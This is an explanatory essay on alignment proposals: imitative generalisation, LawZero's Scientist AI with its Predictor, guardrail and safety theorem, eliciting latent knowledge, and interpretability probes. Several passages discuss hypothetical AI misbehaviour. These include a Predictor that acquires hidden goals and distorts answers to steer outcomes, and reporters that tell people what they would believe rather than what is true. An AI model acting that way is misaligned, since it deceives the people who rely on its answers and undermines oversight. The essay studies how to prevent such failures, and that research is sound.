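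Christiano agreed that the method controls only the average quality of the answers, and that rare failures need another remedy, such as searching for cases in which the network fails. But he argued that people couldn't begin such a search without Z, because they wouldn't know enough to tell good answers from bad ones. This seems right, although it means the scheme depends on a second unsolved problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that the pools are never quite the same in practice, because a network might detect, for example, that time has passed since its training.

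### Why people have to use the explanation

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked whether this differed in any important way from a simpler scheme of training a network to make predictions and explain them, rewarding it for correct predictions and penalizing it for explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing in that scheme makes the explanation match the reasoning behind the predictions, so the explanation may not indicate how the network will behave on new cases.

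In the husky example, a network could detect snow and print "this dog looks like a wolf" under every husky. It would score perfectly on accuracy and plausibility, but would then misclassify huskies on grass. In imitative generalisation, people who have read the guide provide the labels. If the guide describes a wolf-like dog, they look for one on grass as well.

Another reader of Barnes's post, Sanghyeon Seo, gave a smaller example. An army of 50 once beat an army of 5, and an army of 150 beat an army of 15. Who will win when 50 soldiers meet 10? Here are three explanations of the past, each of which predicts a coin toss in any case it doesn't cover:

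| Explanation | Fits both battles | Prediction for 50 against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The larger army wins | Yes | 50 wins |
| An even number beats an odd number | Yes | Coin toss |
| An army exactly ten times as large wins | Yes | Coin toss |

People would find the second and third explanations absurd, so the first gets the highest score. A person who accepts it then predicts that the 50 will win. A network learns to match that person's prediction rather than the outcome of the battle, and it does not influence the explanation.

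Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that this separation would hold. The network that imitates people's use of Z might learn facts about the data that are not written in Z, where people could read them. Christiano answered that such facts would not improve the network's score, because it is trained to predict people's answers, not the true labels. If Z were so unhelpful that a person could only guess among 100 breeds, the network would score best by giving each breed a probability of 1 per cent, even if it could recognise the dog.

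The people also have to reason only from Z and general knowledge. A labeller who already knew what huskies look like might do well even with a bad guide, and we would wrongly credit the guide. Barnes avoids this by assuming that the labellers don't know the breeds. With forecasts about recent history, it would be harder to find people who don't remember what happened.

### From a few pages to a library

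A few pages can't contain everything a large network learns from billions of examples. Christiano accepts that a person with a few pages of notes would forecast worse than one who had practised on the records for years. He wants predictions at least as good as an ordinary network's, because otherwise people would have a strong reason to use the ordinary network. He therefore allows Z to be as large as a library.

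Nobody could read the whole library, so people would consult it with the help of AI. In amplification, a person breaks a question into smaller questions, and models trained on such a person's responses answer them. In debate, two models argue for different answers before a human judge and quote passages from the library that support their case. To label one photograph of a wolf-like dog, the judge might need only the entries on three or four breeds.

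A library lets debaters use the original data without going back through all of it in each debate. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes imagined two debaters who disagree about a physics problem. One thinks reasoning about energy is more likely to give the right answer, and the other prefers to reason about forces. Each is relying on experience with thousands of earlier problems and has no further argument. To settle the matter, the debaters would have to go back through all those problems, and do so again whenever a similar question came up. Learning Z means going through the data once and writing down which approach worked better on which kinds of problem, so that debaters can quote the result.

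Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Barnes's post, suggested that in that case Z makes debate more capable but no safer. Barnes replied that capability and safety are hard to separate. If a model can answer a question only because it learned from a huge dataset, people without Z can search the dataset each time or decline to trust the model, both of which reduce capability, or they can hope the model is right, which reduces safety.

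A library is also much harder to search for than a set of weights. When training a network, we can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the score, but there is no similar calculation for the wording of a text. Christiano suggests having people write and revise candidates so that a model can learn to explore the same way. Language models have since made the search fairly easy for short texts, as the learners of Xiao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues show. For a text of trillions of words, Christiano would train another model to produce any requested part of Z, with Z perhaps arranged as a tree in which each entry leads to slightly simpler ones. The search would then have to work on that model instead of the text.

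Words may also be the wrong medium for some hypotheses. Barnes asks how a blind person could label photographs from a written guide alone. The guide would have to explain how to find edges by doing arithmetic on pixels, and then how to combine edges into ears and tails. It would be extremely long, and the person following it would have little idea what they were doing. On AXRP, Barnes made a similar point about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Writing down everything it has learned would be "horribly inefficient", and people have no natural sense of protein folding to help them follow the text.

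### A network with notes attached

If the library can't express what a network has learned, every readable Z competes with the hypothesis "predict whatever this large network predicts". This hypothesis is easy to understand and fits the data very well, but anyone who adopts it still has to trust the network. Barnes said that the human prior would have to give it a lower probability, and that it was unclear how to make this happen.

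If the network's predictions score 0.01 higher in log-probability per label than a readable guide's, the difference over a million labels is 10,000. To favour the guide despite this, people would have to consider it more probable beforehand than "trust the network" by a factor with more than 4,300 digits. People can't judge probabilities that finely. They could forbid any Z that defers to a network, but then they would have to accept less accurate predictions.

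Z could fit as well as the network if it contained the network. In this form of the proposal, Z consists of a network's weights and notes on what its parts do, and the search adjusts both. Barnes gives the example of a note stating that "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". Labellers run the network on a photograph, see which parts respond, and use the notes to decide on a label. This solves the blind labeller's problem, because the network finds the edges and the person only has to know that it has found pointed ears and a thick coat. The annotated network would be as accurate as the bare one, so an ordinary preference for things that make sense could favour the annotated one.

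The notes have to be true, and the two terms of the score, the likelihood and the prior, penalize different errors in them. If a note says that a part detects pointed ears when it really detects boats, people who rely on the note will mislabel dogs, so the likelihood falls. But if a part that detects snow has the note "husky detector", the likelihood doesn't fall, because the part does exactly what the note implies on the training photographs. The prior can reveal this mistake, but only if people look at how the part is connected. They would see that it takes input from a snow detector and none from the parts for ears, fur or tails, which they would find implausible in a husky detector.

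So this version requires both structural and naming interpretability in a network large enough to compete. It isn't clear what notes would be enough. The proposal also resembles Microscope AI, the idea of reading knowledge out of a network after training it, except that here the search is for a readable network from the start.

Christiano moved towards this version. About a year after his post, he wrote that he had originally imagined Z as much bigger than a network, with another model producing it on request. He now thought that Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network. He reasoned that the weights are already a compressed record of the data, and Z only has to compete with them, so it should be about the same size. His main reservation was that this seemed very hard and might be "just a reframing of the original problem". Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind,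 reached a similar view in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), where he describes Z simply being the weights as "a likely endpoint".

### Scoring what nobody can read whole

Christiano's later comments assume a person with enough time to study a Z as large as the network. He expected that extending the method to people with ordinary limits would be straightforward. Irving gives reasons to doubt this. Predicting one case may take only a few pieces of Z, but Prior(Z) is a single number for all of Z, and people can judge only small pieces at a time.

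People can't judge a library of statements, Z, just by judging each statement and multiplying the probabilities. A thousand independent statements that are each 99 per cent probable have a probability of only about 0.00004 of all being true, and one statement that is certainly false gives the whole library a probability of zero. Irving suggests giving each statement in Z its own probability, so that the library can include uncertain statements.

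Overlap between statements is harder to handle. Irving lists four ways of saying that huskies are big dogs like wolves, and adds the statement that tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each of the five has a probability of 0.9. The four husky statements are either all true or all false, so the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9, and adding the unrelated tomato statement lowers it to about 0.8. Multiplying all five probabilities would wrongly give 0.59. With a thousand ways of describing a husky, multiplying would give about 10^−46, although the right answer is still 0.9.

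It may be hard to fix this problem by grouping statements that mean the same thing and counting each group once. If a network generates the statements, it can probably move from a statement about huskies to one about tomatoes in steps so small that there is no natural place to divide them. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an older experiment in which Bowman and colleagues moved between pairs of sentences in this way. Neighbouring sentences were usually similar, although in one case "i can't do it" came directly before "i can do it".

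Irving hoped that people might still be able to work out the probability of the whole from their judgements of small groups of statements. This can't hold in general, as the wiring of a staircase light shows. There is a switch at the bottom and another at the top, and the light is on exactly when one of the two is up. Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. These four cases are then equally likely, and no others can happen:

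| Bottom switch up | Top switch up | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No |

Any two of the three statements "the bottom switch is up", "the top switch is up" and "the light is on" are both true a quarter of the time, as if they were unrelated. Someone who judged the statements in pairs would treat them like three coin tosses and give all three together a probability of 1/8. But they can never all be true, and half of the eight combinations of true and false are impossible. *Notes on Learning the Prior* has an equivalent example with a four-sided die.

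Judging larger groups of statements can still miss a dependence that shows up only in a group larger still. Suppose the last of ten statements is true exactly when an odd number of the other nine are. Any nine of the ten can look completely independent, even though half of the 1,024 combinations of truth values are impossible.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought ordinary debate could deal with this. In a discussion printed with Irving's document, he imagines one model assigning Z a probability of 10^−30, the product of 10^−13 for the first half and 10^−17 for the second half given the first. Its opponent puts the second figure at 10^−11. They then split the second half in the same way, and continue until they disagree about a single sentence, such as whether a husky is a type of dog.

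Irving objected that in the final step the judge has to say how probable that sentence is given everything else in the library, which is more than anyone can take in. Shah replied that the debaters could quote from the library, as they would in any debate about a large body of text. Irving answered that debate can work for some questions without working for all of them, and that neither he nor Shah could describe what this debate would look like.

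The staircase example suggests that each of them is right in some cases. If the disputed sentence is "the light is on", a debater can win by quoting the two sentences about the switches, because a judge who sees all three will notice the contradiction. Shah's method works whenever a short quotation exposes the problem and a debater can find it. It fails if the contradiction involves ten thousand sentences and disappears when any one of them is missing. Nobody knows how often a search for high-scoring libraries would produce such contradictions. Shah expected that a capable enough system would eventually find arguments that exploit the gap. Irving thought a safety margin of fixed size might still be enough, since even a more intelligent system can't find a flaw that doesn't exist.

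Different parts of a library can also contradict each other. Irving takes an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds readily to demand, while higher minimum wages make sense only if it doesn't. A model might support stimulus in one debate and higher minimum wages in another, and neither judge would notice the contradiction. Evan Hubinger, who also contributed to the document, proposes letting a debater point out what its opponent would have said about a different question. That would expose the contradiction if someone thought to ask about the other policy.

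Ngo objected, more basically, that people are bad at judging how probable even simple statements are, and that this is why they need science. Barnes answered that science mostly supplies new data, and that scientists still need a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit. Barnes added that nothing better is available than the judgement of people with good AI assistance, and that if those people thought a network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. This is a fair answer as long as people can tell when their own judgement is worse than the network's. People may also struggle to assign a probability to a large collection of interacting claims. Barnes suggested asking them only whether a given change makes Z more or less plausible, and was unsure how serious this difficulty would be.

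### What has been tried

In the AXRP interview, Barnes said the direction seemed right but had nothing in mind yet "that actually seems like it would work". In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano still believed that something like amplification combined with imitative generalisation was needed to stop models from learning to say what looks right. As of 2026, no experiment appears to have run the full procedure.

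Parts of it exist in the learners that write hypotheses in English. Ellis tuned the prior on people's ratings of numbers, not on their opinions of the hypotheses. The clinicians in Feng and colleagues' study rated the questions themselves, but only after the search had chosen them. Using such ratings as the search's prior would be a small test of Christiano's idea, but it would not test Irving's objection, because a clinician can read four questions at once.

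## Naming every hidden variable with a sentence: the Scientist AI proposal

Irving's objection applies when people have to judge a whole library of statements at once. Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, propose a system, the Scientist AI, that would not require this. Every quantity it reasons about, including the hidden ones, would be named by an English sentence, and each answer would come with only the few sentences relevant to it. The proposal therefore depends mostly on naming interpretability. A reader can learn a lot from "the seal is worn: 30 per cent", but only if the number is really the system's probability that the seal is worn.

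### From readable theories to readable variables

The idea goes back to Bengio's *AI Scientists*, a blog post from May 2023. He imagined an AI that works like a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. One neural network would write theories, producing each with a frequency roughly proportional to its posterior probability, so simple theories that fit the data would come up most. Another network would learn from these theories to answer questions by posterior averaging. Bengio thought the first network might be made to write its theories in words, mathematics and code, in pieces about the length of a scientific paper.

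In 2024, Bengio added a reason to expect a learner to favour readable theories. If its prior favours short descriptions, theories that people already have gain an advantage, because the learner can cite them instead of spelling them out. Picking one theory from a catalogue of a million takes about 20 bits, while describing a new one might take thousands. He also acknowledged that some theories might be impossible to put fully into words. Chemists, for example, rely on numerical approximations to quantum physics, but the quantities in them have names and definitions. In such cases, he suggested, the concepts should be readable even if the relationships between them are not.

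The current design builds on that fallback. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats a hypothesis as a causal model, a program that specifies what each variable depends on and how, and suggests a prior that favours short programs. The system only estimates the average prediction over all programs, so nobody would see a whole program, and people would read the variables instead.

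Each variable is a statement that is either true or false, and the statement is also the variable's name. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" can be a variable, and so can "Yoshua uttered Hello!", but "Hello!" alone can't, because it is neither true nor false. Every such statement has a variable, so almost all of the variables are latent, meaning the learner never observes whether they are true.

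### Who said what

People write many false things and often write to persuade or please, and a network trained to continue their text can learn to do the same. LawZero would therefore convert the training text into true statements, a process it calls contextualisation. It would enter measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a communication act, which is a record of which source said what, and when.

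| Raw material | Record in the training data | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The output of a program that someone ran | The output | Fact |
| A claim in a Flat Earth Society FAQ | The FAQ made this claim in 2025 | Communication act |
| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said this | Communication act |

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine somebody flooding the internet with pages that call the Earth flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, while a learner with contextualised data would only learn more about the people who make it. In Bayesian terms, if those people would post the same pages whatever shape the Earth was, the pages are equally probable under both hypotheses, so even a million of them would not change the posterior probability that the Earth is flat.

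Training on communication acts alone would teach the system only about what people say. So whenever a record claims X, training has to include "X is true" among the latent variables that might explain the claim. The system must then assign a probability to X and also consider other explanations, such as the speaker's motives. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to generally be the better explanations, because one fact can explain many remarks. For instance, the fact that a chemical is poisonous can explain laboratory reports, warning labels and complaints in several languages.

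The Scientist AI proposal describes what contextualisation has to achieve but doesn't provide a procedure for it. Some statements would be hard to classify as either facts or communication acts. Bengio would treat even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts, which is cautious but leaves few facts outside mathematics, computing and measurement.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The system's Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It can answer directly, in one pass through a neural network, or with help from another trained model, the Explainer, which proposes latent statements that bear on the question. For a mathematical conjecture, a useful proposal might be a sketch of a proof, since the conjecture is much more probable if the sketch is correct.

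The Explainer only generates suggestions, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. Fornasiere and colleagues call these two parts the generator and the estimator, and they therefore require strict neutrality only of the estimator. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover.

Suppose someone asks whether a pump will fail this month, and the Explainer generates the statement "the seal is worn". The Predictor estimates the probability that the statement is true, and the probability that the pump will fail if the seal is worn and if it is not.

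| Condition of the seal | Probability | Chance of failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Not worn | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.185 |

The answer should be 0.185. With twenty latent statements, the sum would cover over a million combinations, so the system would instead draw truth values at random, using the Predictor's probabilities, and average the results. In the pump example, 100 draws would usually give an answer within about 0.02 of the right one.

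Now suppose that the Predictor, when asked directly, puts the chance of failure at 0.4. The worn seal doesn't account for that prediction, which would require a 78 per cent chance that the seal is worn. Either the direct answer depends on something the explanation leaves out, or at least one of the numbers is wrong. The exact posterior never contains such a contradiction, so training that brings the Predictor closer to the posterior should penalise the mismatch.

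Agreement between the numbers proves less than disagreement. Suppose the Explainer proposes "the pump is green" with a probability of 0.3, and the chance of failure is 0.4 whatever the colour. The average is 0.4, as it should be, but the colour explains nothing. A reader could spot this because the chance of failure is the same whether or not the pump is green. It is harder to tell whether 0.5 is the right chance of failure for a worn seal. The Explainer could propose further statements to account for that number, but the last probabilities in the chain would still come straight from the network. Researchers who test whether a language model's written reasoning produces its answers face a similar difficulty, though simple arithmetic exposes some of the Explainer's failures.

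### Asking a network what it knows

A Predictor might also represent a fact internally and give a different answer when asked about it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu, who described the network that predicts footage from tampered cameras, call the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge". They consider adding a reporter, a model that takes the network's internal state and answers questions in English. People would train the reporter on questions whose answers they can check.

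The reporter could learn to translate the internal state into words, or to say what a person would believe after watching the footage. As with Christiano's two policies, people can't tell which it has learned by asking questions whose answers they can check. They can't easily tell by looking inside the network either, because although some number there may rise whenever a camera is faked, it has no label.

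In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that his design avoids much of this problem because its latent variables have names from the start. The system uses the same English for things it has observed and things it hasn't. Since the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts, a network that has learned about cameras, pumps and wear from many other sentences can interpret "the camera shows a sound seal, but the seal is worn" the first time it encounters that sentence. The two kinds of record also let people ask either how probable it is that the seal is worn or how probable it is that an inspector would call it worn. With an ordinary language model, he said, people can only ask what some person would say.

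Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, accepts that this is only a partial solution. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown" and learns only from statements that are certainly true or false. He argues that, with enough data and computation, its confident answers will be right, and at worst it will answer "unknown" to something it could have worked out. That error could be acceptable in a system that doesn't act when the answer is "unknown".

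Questions about future harm rarely have certain answers, so he rephrases them as questions about probability. It may be uncertain whether a drug will hurt a patient, but the data and the prior determine whether the posterior probability of harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95. That question has a true-or-false answer, which enough computation could find. The argument applies in the limit of infinite data and computation, and a real Predictor could still be confidently wrong about unusual cases.

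### Whether the names stay attached

Critics of the proposal reply that a large network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior is as hard to read as any other large network. Its readability therefore depends entirely on the English names given to its hidden variables, and attaching the right names is the problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed. The critics also ask what in the training would distinguish a confident true answer from a confident false one on an unfamiliar case.

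Suppose a certain lubricant hides wear on the pump's seals, so inspectors always pass the seals it covers. The system has a million inspection reports, and it could use "the seal is worn" to mean either actual wear or wear that an inspector would notice. The second meaning predicts the reports at least as well as the first, so the reports give no reason to prefer the first, which is what people intended.

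Bengio and colleagues would answer that the system has other data, such as early failures of seals that passed inspection and metal particles that laboratories find in the oil. Actual wear explains the reports, the failures and the particles together. If "the seal is worn" meant wear that an inspector would notice, the system would need another variable for wear that inspectors miss, and its account of the data would be longer. The sentence "an inspector would call the seal worn" also has its own variable, so there is little reason for the two sentences to mean the same thing.

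That is a good answer for seals, because wear has consequences that people record. It is less convincing for a person's intentions, which Bengio and colleagues class as unobservable and for which the data are mostly what people said. It also doesn't help with tampering that leaves no trace in any record. When the records don't settle whether a statement is true, its posterior probability depends on how the prior connects it to statements they do settle. If the prior connects "the seal is worn" to the wrong thing, even perfect Bayesian inference will give the probability of something other than what people asked about.

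Bengio and colleagues assume, without proof, that the names will be right, citing how well current language models handle meaning and the argument about shorter accounts of the data. When a sentence is ambiguous, they want the system to spread its probability over the possible meanings, so that one dangerous reading is enough to raise its estimate of harm. They also acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs that no sentence expresses. When asked which part of his plan might prove hardest, Bengio named drift in the meanings of latent variables, which he could not completely rule out.

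The critics are therefore right that naming the variables assumes a large part of the solution. But the assumption is more specific than "the network is honest", and people can test it wherever they have measurements to compare with the answers. Some critics would be more impressed by a demonstration on a task where opaque networks are currently best, such as predicting text. The demonstration would have to produce hypotheses that people understand and that let them predict much better than before.

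### What the 2026 safety result proves

The main theorem in the 2026 paper concerns a different danger, that the Predictor might acquire goals of its own and distort its answers to serve them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict a World Cup match correctly, so he forecasts a defeat and then loses on purpose. A Predictor could learn to influence outcomes in a similar way if training rewarded it based on what happened after it answered.

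LawZero would therefore train the Predictor only on a fixed set of past data and never reward it for the effects of its answers, a condition called consequence invariance. The Predictor may still forecast what would happen if it gave a certain answer, but training can't favour the answer for that reason. Bengio and colleagues illustrate a formal version of this condition with a marker that moves left or right along a line, where each forecast shifts the odds of the next move. If an invariant Predictor pushes the marker right at position 5, it must push it equally hard to the left at −5. It therefore can't drive the marker to 10 from everywhere on the line. It could still drive the marker to 0, the line's point of symmetry, so the condition doesn't rule out every kind of steering.

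The system also has a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, but also a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. The 2026 guardrail uses the Predictor's single estimate, which approximates the posterior average, whereas the rule Bengio described in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* searches for a cautious hypothesis among the plausible ones.

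Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an agreed limit. They prove that, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

The definitions of R and C group all the networks that random initialisation could produce by how far their answers are from the posterior, as measured by the training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any group. After training, the dangerous share of each group is therefore at most C times R, and so is the average over the groups, which is the chance of a dangerous Predictor. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, that chance would be at most one in a billion.

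The strength of the result therefore depends on the argument that C and R are small, since nobody can calculate either directly. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before serious harm occurred. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

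They give this figure only to show the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. But the mistakes could easily have a common cause. A Predictor that took growing dependence on the chatbot for a sign of recovery might misjudge most of the 10,000 messages because of that single misunderstanding, which is far more probable than 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an error would tend to conflict with paraphrases and contradictions elsewhere, and that training penalises such conflicts. This is a plausible expectation about training, but it isn't part of the proof.

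The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This would be difficult to check. Researchers can't sample Predictors at random and count the dangerous ones, because the groups that matter most contain accurate Predictors, which random initialisation almost never produces. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among trained networks with similar losses. If the search found many, it would show that the estimate of R was too low, but it could not show that R is small.

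The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior rather than by what would really happen, so a Predictor can count as safe and still contribute to a disaster if the data contain no hint of the hazard. Even with the exact posterior, the guardrail's safety over a long series of answers is a further assumption, because many small increases in risk can add up. Bengio and colleagues leave out deliberate misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes, rigged training data, and agents built around the Predictor.

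The theorem holds whether or not anyone reads the explanations. It would apply even to a Predictor that answered every question directly and never used the Explainer. Explanations matter only to the informal argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden goal would either show up in explanations, where people could find it, or cause a pattern of errors that raises the training loss. For this reason, they say, their guarantee does not need a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge. But the guardrail's question about harm is written in English, so the guardrail still depends on the word "harm" keeping its meaning.

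### Planned experiments

The 2026 paper proposes experiments but reports none. LawZero's accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the paper's argument a formal case that rests on assumptions. Several of the proposed tests concern the sentences used as names. Researchers could check whether the Predictor gives a statement and its translation the same probability, avoids believing two contradictory statements, and separates "X is true" from "someone said X" on topics where it has seen few established facts.

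Passing these tests would be encouraging but would not establish what a sentence stands for in the Predictor. If "the seal is worn" stood for wear that inspectors notice, its French translation could stand for the same thing, and the two probabilities would agree. A more informative test would keep some laboratory measurements out of the training data, choose seals that inspectors had wrongly passed, and check whether the Predictor's probabilities agreed with the measurements rather than with the inspectors' judgments.

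Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to train small models (under about 10 billion weights) from scratch and to fine-tune existing strong models on contextualised data. He hoped to show that deception falls as fine-tuning continues, without any loss of ability. Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training from scratch, but the theorem assumes that training starts from a random network, so it would not cover a model fine-tuned from one that had already learned to imitate people. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

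## Recovering hypotheses from a network after training

LawZero wants a network's variables to have English names from the start of training. Others expect the strongest learners to remain ordinary neural networks, whose internal variables have no names. Ordinary networks predict text, images and the shapes of proteins better than any list of rules. Interpreting a network after training doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the network stays the same. They think people should let training find the hypotheses that predict best, and then work out what those hypotheses are.

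The most ambitious version of this is Microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. People train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves instead of using the network directly. In the imagined world without Newtonian mechanics, astronomers would examine the network that forecasts the planets until they found the law of gravity in it, then forecast the comet themselves. The network might fail badly on comets, but this would do little harm if nobody used it to forecast them.

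Like imitative generalisation, Microscope AI assumes that people could understand some account of everything a useful network knows. Nobody has such an account for a large network, but researchers can recover part of one in several ways.

### Fitting rules to a network's answers

The transformer that Lake and colleagues trained on artificial number games is a convenient place to start, because they know which Bayesian model it imitates. They then trained it further on people's yes-or-no answers to 178 sets of examples. This second stage, which they call behavioural tuning, moved the network away from the Bayesian model wherever people's answers differed from it. To find out what had changed, they approximated the network's answers with a weighted mixture of the number sets on the Bayesian model's list:

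answer for x ≈ (1 − γ) · Σ w(h) · [x in h] + γ · 0.5

Here [x in h] is 1 if the set h contains x and 0 otherwise. The weights w(h) are positive and add up to 1, and γ is the share of the answer that the formula treats as guesswork. This looks like posterior averaging, except that a fitting program chooses the weights. For each set of examples, it looks for the weights and the γ that minimise

average over x of D[network's answer ‖ mixture's answer] + 0.005 · H(w)

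The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two answers, averaged over the numbers from 1 to 100. The second penalises long mixtures using H(w), the entropy of the weights, which is 0 when one set has all the weight and about 4.6 when a hundred sets share it equally. A hundred equally weighted sets are therefore better than one only if they reduce the average divergence by more than 0.023.

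For the examples 8, 80 and 48, the fit gives "multiples of 8" a weight of 0.26, "ending in 8" 0.24 and "evens" 0.17, with the rest on other sets. The original Bayesian model gave "multiples of 8" nearly all the weight. If we count only these three sets and ignore γ, the mixture accepts 88 with probability 0.67, 16 with 0.43 and 18 with 0.41.

The weight on "ending in 8" is odd, because 80 doesn't end in 8. A Bayesian learner with these hypotheses would have given that one a likelihood of zero and ruled it out. The fitted weights therefore can't be posterior probabilities, although they occupy the same place in the formula. They summarise the network's answers to one set of examples, and the weights for different sets need not come from a single prior.

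### How much of the network the rules capture

The tuned network predicted people's answers better than the other models in all four kinds of concept learning that Lake and colleagues studied. In the number game, they also tuned the Bayesian model on the same human data. The results below are for 51 sets of examples held out for testing. The error is the root-mean-square difference between a model's probability of "yes" and the share of people who said yes.

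| Model | Correlation with people | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Same sets, with a prior fitted to people | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Fitted prior, and sets with fuzzy membership | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network trained on the Bayesian model, then on people | 0.81 | 0.153 |

Changing how much the Bayesian model favours each set made almost no difference. Letting numbers belong to a set to different degrees gave the model about four fifths of the tuned network's advantage in fit, measured by the log-likelihood of people's answers. But this fuzzy version has 518,569 adjustable parameters, and fitting them can change what each set contains. A set labelled "evens" began as the even numbers, but the label may not describe it well afterwards. The short mixtures avoid this problem by keeping every set exact, so they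 can show fuzziness only indirectly, by mixing several sets.

Lake and colleagues tested the fitting method on the network before tuning, when it still imitated a model with known hypotheses. They generated 1,600 games and checked whether the method gave the largest weight to the hypothesis used to generate each one. It did in 97.1 per cent of the games with mathematical rules, but in only 1.9 per cent of those with intervals. They had expected the low figure for intervals, because intervals that differ by a number or two produce nearly the same answers. For rules about coloured shapes, the figure was 99.2 per cent, although the method only had to choose among the fairly simple rules in the test, rather than all the rules the language could express.

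The test is encouraging, but it is easier than the real task. The right answer was always on the list, and the mathematical games were ones in which the Bayesian model could identify the rule. After tuning, the network may use a rule that isn't on the list, and the fit would then describe it using the closest listed rules. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss new hypotheses and changes in how the network combines hypotheses. Answers alone can also be ambiguous. A network that gives every number a probability of 0.5 might be guessing or giving equal weight to "evens" and "odds".

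Even so, the researchers learned something about people from the fits. Tuning shifted weight towards simpler rules such as "evens" and "ending in 8", and the rules that best described the network's answers about shapes had 2.2 fewer operations on average than before tuning. This is a small-scale example of Microscope AI, in which a network learned something from human behaviour that psychologists can now build into a model they understand.

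### A posterior inside the network

The mixture fit uses only a network's answers, so it would give the same result for two networks that reached the same answers in different ways. Other researchers look at a network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) searched a transformer's activations for a posterior.

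They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. One of their examples endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has three hypotheses about what is due next, and can revise their probabilities after each symbol x:

new probability of state j ∝ Σ old probability of state i · P(x and a move to j | i)

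Shai and colleagues call the resulting set of probabilities a belief state. It is the posterior over the hidden states.

| Symbols seen | The 0 is next | The 1 is next | The random bit is next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Whether a reader has seen 1, 0 or 0, 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after next is certain to be 0 only if the reader has seen 0, 1. A network that predicts only one symbol at a time still has to distinguish the two cases, or it will predict less accurately a step later.

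For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states whose possible posteriors form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They took the 64 activations that the trained transformer produces after its last layer and fitted a linear formula, called a probe, that turns them into three probabilities. The probe's output reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the probe on a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which posterior went with which input, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle, which makes it unlikely that the probe itself imposed the fractal shape.

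Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Here all the layers together contained the posterior, though no single layer did. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between the true posteriors, with an R² (the share of variation in one quantity that another explains) of 0.95. For distances between next-symbol predictions, R² was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept information about its position in the sequence beyond what it needed to predict the next symbol.

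These processes had only three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues note that for ordinary language the full posterior would have more dimensions than the activations, so a network could hold only a compressed form of it. They did not test whether the network uses the belief states for Bayesian updating. A failed probe would not prove that a network has no posterior, because one hand-built transformer predicts the staircase-like process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

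### A hidden variable in ordinary prose

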